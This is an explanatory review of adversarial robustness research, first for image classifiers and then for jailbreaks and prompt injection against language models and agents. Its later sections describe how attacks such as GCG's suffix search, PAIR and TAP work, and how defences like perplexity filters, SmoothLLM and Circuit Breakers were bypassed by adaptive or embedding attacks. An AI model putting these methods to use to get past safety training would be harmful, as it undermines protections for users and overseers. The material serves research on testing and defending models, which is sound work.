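The second term in TRADES compares the network's answers only with each other, so it needs no correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) therefore applies TRADES to unlabelled images too, using labels from an ordinarily trained network. TRADES also has a weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, cites later work in which it masked gradients under certain settings.

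### More data and larger networks

The table gives the accuracy of several networks on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 (7.9/255 for TRADES). The last row is for MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training.

| Network | Year | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
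| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best without extra data | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Same architecture, with extra data | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

TRADES gained nine points of robust accuracy over the method of Mądry and colleagues on the same architecture, but lost about two points of accuracy on unaltered images. Extra training data improved both kinds of accuracy. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers later used generative models to make millions more in the same style. By 2023, training sets of up to 50 million generated images had raised the record for robust accuracy to 71.07%.

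Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how far this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images, so the first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and poor-quality generated images raise it. The fit suggested that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, scored about one point higher than a record-holder with 267 million parameters and the same training budget. A larger budget, with 500 million training samples, produced the 73.71% in the table.

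The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model took a little over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude from a single family of networks, so it is weak evidence for where the ceiling lies. It is better evidence that scaling up the same method is a poor way to approach that ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and new architectures.

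They also tested whether people could classify the 2,629 altered images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at all of them. The people got about 64% right, about 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object or showed something else. If people would have classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The sample was only three people, who already knew the project, but the result undermines the assumption behind the ε limit that changes of up to 8/255 never alter what a picture shows. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and people about 96%.

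### The best scores on RobustBench

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. In July 2026, when the comparison was made, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and MeanSparse had the best scores for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its best ImageNet model classified 78.80% of unaltered images correctly and 62.12% under attack, with ε at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. Attacks lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on ImageNet and 18 on CIFAR-10.

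In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took networks that others had already trained adversarially, including the 73.71% network, and added an operation that removes small variations of a feature around its average. This weakens adversarial changes more than it harms ordinary accuracy. Like rounding, the operation also removes the slope of those small variations, so it might mask gradients. It added 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 as measured with AutoAttack, but that gain is less certain than the original network's score because AutoAttack wasn't designed for this operation.

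Robust models are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the best ordinary classifiers reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, 5.9 and 12.2 points above the MeanSparse models. Part of this gap comes from the ordinary classifiers' better architectures. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, robust ones scored an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. The loss in accuracy has been shrinking, with the average robust ImageNet model scoring 62.6% on unaltered images in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. It is still large on harder problems. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model scored 75.13% on unaltered images and 44.78% under attack.

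The exact figures also depend on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tested ImageNet models from the leaderboard on 1,000 images. For eleven of them, AutoAttack gave accuracies 2.3 to 6 points lower than a 100-step PGD attack did.

### Randomised smoothing

A better attack could lower any of these scores. To guarantee a minimum score, a designer needs a proof that covers every perturbation within the limit. As of 2019, exact verification methods could handle only moderate-sized networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided this problem by adding random noise to the network's inputs, which allows a proof that does not depend on the network's internal workings.

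Their method turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. Let pA be the probability that f returns this top label on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its label for every perturbation whose length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is less than

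R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f must give similar answers on both. Cohen and colleagues showed that, for two labels, the f whose answers change most is a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to the shift. If 90% of the cloud is on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64 when σ = 0.5. A shift of 0.64 puts the centre on the boundary, where the labels tie, and any shorter shift leaves "cat" ahead. Since this is the worst case, the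 guarantee holds for every f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

In practice, pA has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network and used a cautious lower estimate, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If the network classified 90,000 of the copies as "cat", the estimate would be about 0.897 and the certified radius 0.63. Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. The procedure declines to answer if no label is clearly ahead, and an attacker can exploit this with a perturbation that brings two labels close to a tie.

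More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of images, and it classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. For a radius of 1 these figures fell to 37% and 57%, and for a radius of 3 to 12% and 44%.

These certificates cover much smaller changes than the AutoAttack tests on ImageNet. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and moving all of them by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale if the attacker changes every value equally. The certified 49% is therefore guaranteed, but only for very small changes, while MeanSparse's 62.12% is an uncertain estimate for a much stronger attack.

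### Attacks outside the assumed limit

Protection can fall quickly once an attacker exceeds the limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, and it kept 89.3% accuracy at that limit under their strongest attack, but accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. Larger limits are also harder to defend in general. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD scored 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where random guessing would score 10%. No defence is possible once an attacker can move every value by more than half the scale, because the attacker can then turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

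The 2019 review found that training on PGD attacks protects mainly against the types of attack used in training. *Auto-ART* cites the MultiRobustBench benchmark, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could use whichever attack worked best, robustness was below random guessing. Smoothing has the same limit. A certificate for a radius of 1 covers changing one pixel by the full 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each, but it gives no assurance against a sticker on part of a road sign.

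### Slow progress, or an unsolved toy problem?

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". Later results give this some support. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to 75%, and the gain did not come from sacrificing accuracy on unaltered images, which also rose.

Bartoldson and colleagues nevertheless call the problem "still unsolved", even on what they describe as a toy dataset. After seven years of work, the best network fails on about a quarter of the test images. Progress has also slowed, with the record rising by about 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and by about 9 in the next four years, while training sets grew to hundreds of millions of images. Invalid test images explain some of the shortfall, but with those removed, the 73.71% network still scored 17 points below people.

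The second reading matters more for security, because an attacker can often try again. If each photograph independently has a 25% chance of fooling the classifier, an attacker with five photographs has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Adversarial training still makes the attack harder, since against an ordinary network it succeeds with practically every photograph.

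## How did the cycle restart with language models?

When companies began releasing chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, researchers tested them with attack methods developed for image classifiers. These methods worked badly at first. An attack on an image classifier aims to produce a wrong label while changing the image by no more than a set limit, ε, but a jailbreak has no such exact goal or limit, and the attacker has to construct it from words.

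### What changed when the input became text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can raise a pixel value in an image by 0.01 and see whether the loss rises, but cannot move a word 1% of the way to another word. Gradients still exist, because the model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. But a small step along the gradient usually leads to an embedding that matches no token, so the attacker cannot enter it as text.

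The limit ε also loses its purpose, which was to keep the correct label from changing. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmful output is a failure whatever the prompt looked like, so a jailbreak can have any length and wording. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, and argued that a defence is valuable if it makes attacks require much more computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker ample computing power to test whether a defence works at all. It argues that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary chips lacks the kind of computational security that cryptographers rely on.

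Attack success is also harder to measure. Early studies searched the model's replies for set phrases, and later ones mostly asked a second language model to judge whether a reply was harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any non-refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can also get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful replies as the judge.

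The attackers changed as well. A simple program finds better attacks on image classifiers than any person could. But Rando and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both report that people who write role-play scenes or build up a request over several messages still regularly outperform automated search against chatbots. That makes defences harder to test, since designers can't automate human ingenuity.

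### Robust models or weak attacks?

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether models trained to be helpful and harmless stay harmless when someone searches for the worst possible input. They used two existing text optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, to search for 30 tokens that would make a model produce a toxic phrase when added to the user's message. When the tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, and 61% of the time on a chat model without safety training. On Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

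Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems that they knew had solutions. They took pieces of text that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way and tried up to a million short token sequences in front of each, looking for one that produced a rare continuation. For example, the model almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if an earlier token opens a bracket, it may close the bracket instead. They then tested whether the attacks could find any sequence that produced that rare continuation. ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 31% and 10%.

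The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that it was robust, and experiments on models that also accept images gave some evidence that it was not. Carlini and colleagues used PGD to alter the pixels, with practically no limit on the size of the change, and made three open models produce toxic text every time. These models convert an image into embeddings and process them alongside the word embeddings, so some embeddings clearly led to harmful output. It remained open whether any typed text could have the same effect, but they conjectured that a better text optimiser would find some.

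### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A month later, a team that included Carlini and Nasr published such an optimiser. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, called it Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix s of 20 tokens, chosen to solve this problem:

minimise L(s) = −log p(target opening | request + s)

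In the target opening, the model agrees to help and restates the request. A model that begins this way usually goes on to give the harmful answer. The restatement matters because, without it, a suffix could get the model to agree by changing the subject to something harmless.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, and 640,000 ways to replace a single token in any one of them. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would lower the loss, and shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 replacements in all. These estimates are rough because the gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore draws 512 candidates at random from the shortlist, runs each through the model to measure its actual loss, and keeps the best. It then computes a new gradient and repeats the process,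 for 500 steps in the published experiments.

Finding one suffix takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidate evaluations. Jain and colleagues estimate that the attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

GCG's search loop differs only slightly from that of AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two with the same number of evaluations on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. GCG got the model to produce an exact harmful string in 57% of cases, against 3% for AutoPrompt. To find a suffix that works on many requests, the team added up the losses for 25 requests, bringing in each new one only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A suffix found this way succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. Some suffixes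 also worked on closed models.

Rewording prompts by hand could make the attack more effective. For the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, one member of the team spent at most 30 seconds each rewording the readable part of the prompt, and got nearly all of them to work.

### Language models that write attacks

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (October 2023) introduced PAIR, which replaced the numerical search with a conversation between models. One language model writes a prompt and sends it to the target. A judge scores the reply, and the attacking model uses the reply and the score to write a better prompt. PAIR needs neither gradients nor a graphics processor. It had little success against Llama-2 and the first two versions of Claude, which had more extensive safety training than the other targets.

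*Tree of Attacks* (2023) extended this to several lines of attack at once. In its method, TAP, the attacking model writes several variations of each prompt. Before the target receives them, an evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the original request. TAP then keeps the prompts that get the highest-scoring replies and branches from them again. The process ends when a prompt succeeds or the tree reaches a set depth, as *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes. TAP often needed fewer than 30 queries, and still had a high success rate with fewer than 50 when a separate model, Llama Guard, screened the target's replies.

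GCG usually produces strings that no person would write, whereas PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts whose meaning gets the model to comply. A defence that detects or disrupts strange text may therefore stop GCG but do much less against PAIR and TAP.

### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

The simplest way to recognise strange text is to measure its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict:

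perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Suppose a prompt has 40 such tokens, followed by a suffix of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 1/10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 290 because the ordinary text lowers the average, but a filter that examines ten tokens at a time would measure 10,000 inside the suffix.

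Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter, setting each threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request that had no suffix. The filters caught nearly all GCG prompts on five models. They also rejected 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, which the team considered too many for a filter that blocks every prompt it flags.

The team then added perplexity to GCG's loss so that the search would favour suffixes that were both effective and predictable. A small weight on perplexity got nearly all prompts past the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth past the ten-token one, and by then the suffix hardly worked as a jailbreak. An image attack would have met both goals easily. Jain and colleagues concluded that filters might be more useful for text than they had been for images, but warned that better optimisers could change this. PAIR, which appeared a month later, could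 get around the filter without a better optimiser because its prompts read like ordinary English.

Their second defence had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a request but usually drops a meaningless suffix. On Vicuna, this cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. Paraphrasing helped little on Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10%. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model's weights can use GCG against it. The team demonstrated this by finding a prompt that made one such model reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. Without the weights, this would probably be much harder.

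Researchers still use both defences as standard tests for new attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) applied them to an attack that plants text in an AI assistant's long-term memory. A strict perplexity threshold suppressed some cruder attacks. The text planted by this attack looked natural, so the threshold could not stop it without noticeably harming the assistant's normal work.

### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted randomised smoothing to text after noticing that GCG suffixes often stop working if a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes N copies of each prompt, randomly replaces a set percentage of the characters in each copy, and collects the model's replies. A judge labels each reply as harmful or not, and the system returns a reply that matches the majority label. With more than six copies, this reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2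 to below 1% on both.

The vote makes the defence more reliable than a single altered copy. Suppose the changes disable the attack in each copy with probability α = 0.8. With ten copies and a harmless reply in the event of a tie, the defence succeeds if at least five copies are harmless:

Σ from t = 5 to 10 of C(10, t) × 0.8ᵗ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵗ ≈ 0.994

Robey and colleagues derived a formula for α from the length of the prompt and the share of characters changed. Their guarantee assumes that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix change. It is much weaker than the image certificates of Cohen and colleagues because it doesn't cover attacks that survive such changes, and an attacker can look for one. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) has since presented work on a more realistic certificate for the same defence.

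The team also tried an adaptive attack. Because randomly replacing characters leaves GCG without a usable gradient, they ran GCG on a smoother stand-in for the defence and used the resulting suffixes against the real one. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. Given the results on GPT-2, though, a failed text attack is only modest evidence that a defence is good.

SmoothLLM had limited success against readable prompts from the start. Its four developers had also worked on PAIR, and they reported that the defence only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it did much better on GPT-3.5. The defence also reduced ordinary performance. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. One remedy is to return the reply to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no attack. *Defending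 Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argued that changing characters can make normal requests unintelligible, and proposed random changes that preserve meaning instead.

SmoothLLM is still a common point of comparison. In August 2026, *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* tested a new attack against a perplexity filter and against SmoothLLM, set to make six copies of each prompt and change 10% of the characters in each copy.

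### R2D2 and Circuit Breakers

Adversarial training had been the most durable empirical defence for images. Generating each new attack for training took ten steps or fewer with images, but a single GCG suffix could take hours. Jain and colleagues instead trained on human-written harmful prompts, but GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train against GCG itself with less computation. The method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of suffixes and improves some of them with a few GCG steps as training proceeds, instead of building each attack from scratch. The model learns to refuse these prompts while also training on ordinary conversations. The team claimed the best robustness to GCG at the time, measured on their own collection of harmful requests, also called HarmBench.

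Later in 2024, Andy Zou, the first author of the GCG paper, led a team that proposed training without any attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that different jailbreaks must all bring the model into similar internal states before it can write a harmful answer. Their method changes those states, called representations, which are the lists of numbers that the model's inner layers compute as it processes text. Training compares each new representation, h, with the one that a frozen copy of the original model computes for the same text, h₀:

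L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If h₀ is (3, 4), the cosine is 1 for h = (3, 4) and 0 for h = (4, −3). The first term therefore pushes the model's representations of harmful text away from the ones that led to harmful answers, and generation tends to break down into nonsense. The second term keeps representations of ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually moves to an equal balance. Many of the harmful examples contain only an answer, without the request, because a request might trigger the model's existing refusal and prevent training from reaching the representations that need changing.

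The table gives the success rates that Zou and colleagues reported for attacks on versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

| Attack | Ordinary training | R2D2 | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP, with prompts from another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
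| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Altered embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

As with image classifiers, adversarial training protected mainly against the attack used in training. R2D2 did best against GCG and gave little protection from PAIR or TAP. It also scored 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary model and 7.53 for Circuit Breakers. Some of that gap may come from other differences in training. The ordinary model was a weak baseline, complying with more than half of the harmful requests without any attack. On Llama-3-8B, which complied with 12.4% of them without an attack, Circuit Breakers reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5%.

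Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" and presented its results against embedding attacks as a worst-case test. In these attacks, the attacker changes the embeddings directly and does not need to find matching text. In July 2024, a month after the paper appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that a few simple changes to the embedding attack raised its success rate to 100%.

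That result disproves the worst-case claim, but not necessarily the claims about typed prompts. Zou and colleagues had described embedding attacks as unrealistically strong, and Schwinn accepted that the finding might not carry over to more realistic attackers. Users can't run the attack through an ordinary chat service, but anyone can run it on an open-weight model. But as Jain and colleagues had noted, someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing and may not need an adversarial input.

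Developers still train models against known attacks, and researchers are still working on defences that act on internal representations. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) presents pairing HarmBench with R2D2 as a way to develop attacks and defences together. Circuit Breakers did less well in later tests. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found it and eleven other defences vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

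## How should a claimed defence be tested?

Defensive distillation and Circuit Breakers both looked stronger than they were because their designers tested them with attacks that were too weak. Researchers have developed testing rules that should show when an attack is too weak, before anyone relies on the defence.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of such rules in February 2019. They included a rule only if it would have revealed the flaw in several evaluations they knew of. A designer should start by stating a threat model, which may limit how far the attacker can change an image but should not limit how the attacker searches. Almost any real attacker who can compute 100 steps of gradient descent can also compute 1,000, so a defence that holds only against short attacks offers little security.

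The designer should then try as hard as possible to break the defence with adaptive attacks. Existing attacks with default settings are a poor test, since their developers tuned them on earlier defences. Testing against an attacker who does not know about the defence is no better. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against it. By 2019 they regretted not saying so explicitly, and they discouraged other researchers from citing the study to justify such tests.

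An adaptive attack can be faulty. If a defence relies on randomness, the designer can fix the random choices and attack again. The attack should now succeed, and if it still fails, it is probably faulty. A new attack should also break a model already known to be weak.

Designers should also release their code and trained models so that others can repeat the test. Without them, checking is slow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as evaluating them. Even published code often fails to run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) spent a few hours on each of 211 papers whose defences had public code, and could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, so they do not show that the papers were wrong.

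Carlini and colleagues call the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A defence could satisfy every item and still be useless. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the strongest defences known at the time, even though it did not satisfy every item.

### Sanity checks and a masked gradient

Some results show that an attack is not working properly, even before anyone has designed a better one. White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as black-box ones, and many gradient steps should do at least as well as one. Raising the perturbation limit ε gives the attacker more options and removes none, so it should never increase accuracy. With no limit, the attack is trivial and accuracy must fall to zero.

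The results in the following table are invented. Suppose a designer claims 68% robust accuracy for a new CIFAR-10 defence at ε = 8/255, based on twenty steps of PGD, and a reviewer runs further tests.

| Attack | Access | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 89% |
| Random noise | – | 8/255 | 86% |
| FGSM, one step | White-box | 8/255 | 61% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 8/255 | 68% |
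| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 128/255 | 57% |
| Images transferred from an undefended network | Black-box | 8/255 | 42% |
| Random search using the model's outputs | Black-box | 8/255 | 33% |
| Every attack at 8/255, image by image | – | 8/255 | 27% |

The clearest sign of trouble is the 57% accuracy under PGD at ε = 128/255. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same grey, so accuracy should be no higher than the 10% of random guessing. PGD has therefore missed many adversarial examples that certainly exist. At 8/255, PGD is less effective than single-step FGSM, and the attacks that never use the defence's gradient are the most effective. This pattern suggests gradient masking.

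The last row counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. This accuracy is lower than under any single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. The robust accuracy is at most 27%, and may be much lower. The reviewer should find out what is blocking the gradient, get around it (with BPDA if the defence rounds pixel values, for example), and run PGD again.

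Real defences have produced similar tables. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 defence that kept 89.48% accuracy under a gradient attack with the usual loss. Random search reduced this to 35.82%, and a gradient attack with a different loss reduced it to zero. A defence can pass these checks and still be weak. For instance, black-box attacks often fail against randomised models, so comparing white-box and black-box results may not expose the weakness.

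### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could get their evaluations wrong, partly because every attack has settings that the tester must choose well. They built AutoAttack so that anyone could run a strong test without choosing settings.

AutoAttack's first component is Auto-PGD, an automatic version of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a defence look robust. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. The only remaining setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

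The second component runs Auto-PGD with another loss. The gradient of the usual one, cross-entropy, vanishes when the logits are very large, as it did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein divided one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here Z_y is the logit of the correct label. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so scaling up the logits cannot mask this gradient. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

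The other two components are older methods. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack is a black-box method that makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. The four methods fail on different defences. On the defence where it did worst, Auto-PGD with the usual loss left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four methods did. The corresponding gaps were 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the new loss.

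Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component. For all but one, the robust accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of them. One model for handwritten digits fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from running a form of PGD from 180 starting points. AutoAttack used the same settings for every model, so most of the original evaluations had missed weaknesses that an attack not tailored to the defence could find.

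### RobustBench and the limits of a standard attack

A standard attack gives reliable results only on some kinds of model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets three conditions for its leaderboard. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, must always give the same output for the same image, and must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These conditions exclude defences that round pixel values, add randomness or, like Defense-GAN, search for a replacement image. Some of these defences may be useful, and randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, but no standard attack measures them all reliably. The organisers accept that excluding them may bias the leaderboard.

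Entrants to the leaderboard must also have a public paper and give the organisers their trained model, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. If the designers supply only their own results, the organisers mark the entry as unverified and may later remove it. The leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, so outsiders can correct a score by submitting a better attack.

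k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that masked gradients on purpose, had a claimed accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had removed more than ten percentage points after the gradient attacks had finished, although a black-box attack should add almost nothing at that stage. They ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 percentage points, which builds one of the 2019 sanity checks into the software.

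Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it is best treated only as that because designers can overfit to it. The attack is public and never changes, so a designer can try many versions of a defence and publish whichever scores best. Some of the improvement may then be specific to AutoAttack. The risk grows with the importance of the score, and Bunzel describes RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Attack designers can overfit too. Many tested new methods only on the networks of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, and by 2020 the two best attacks on the Mądry network differed by just 0.03 points.

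### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo

Jailbreaks have no ε and no equivalent of AutoAttack, so language-model benchmarks mostly standardise the forbidden requests and the grading. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers when they designed HarmBench. Changing only the maximum length of the model's reply could shift an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes that maximum at 512 tokens.

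HarmBench contains 510 kinds of harmful behaviour, of which 110 involve an image. Another 100 come with supporting material, such as a profile of the person the model is asked to deceive, so that a search engine could not easily supply the answer. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 of the behaviours but not on the other 410. Its developers ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

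A model can score perfectly on a test that contains only harmful requests by refusing everything. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. A defence that reacts to keywords is likely to refuse both.

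JailbreakBench also has a public archive of successful jailbreak prompts, which is useful for repeating earlier experiments. However, Chao and colleagues warn that prompts developed on an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. The archive is fixed, so a defence can block every prompt in it without being robust.

AgentDojo tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *AutoAdvExBench* describes it as a test of whether models can solve complex tasks, such as handling an email client, in a realistic adversarial setting. Prompt injection is often easier to grade than a jailbreak, since a program can check whether the agent took the injected action, such as forwarding an email. But a fixed set of injections has the same weakness as a fixed set of jailbreaks. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares a fixed attack with an adaptive one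 on ten defences. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences kept the fixed attack's success rate close to zero, but the adaptive attack succeeded more often against four of those five.

### How graders err

In most jailbreak tests, a person or a program has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic graders on 300 replies. Three experts labelled the 200 replies to jailbreak prompts and agreed about 95% of the time. The other 100 were harmless examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

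| Grader | Agreement with human labels | Harmless replies marked harmful | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's grader | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
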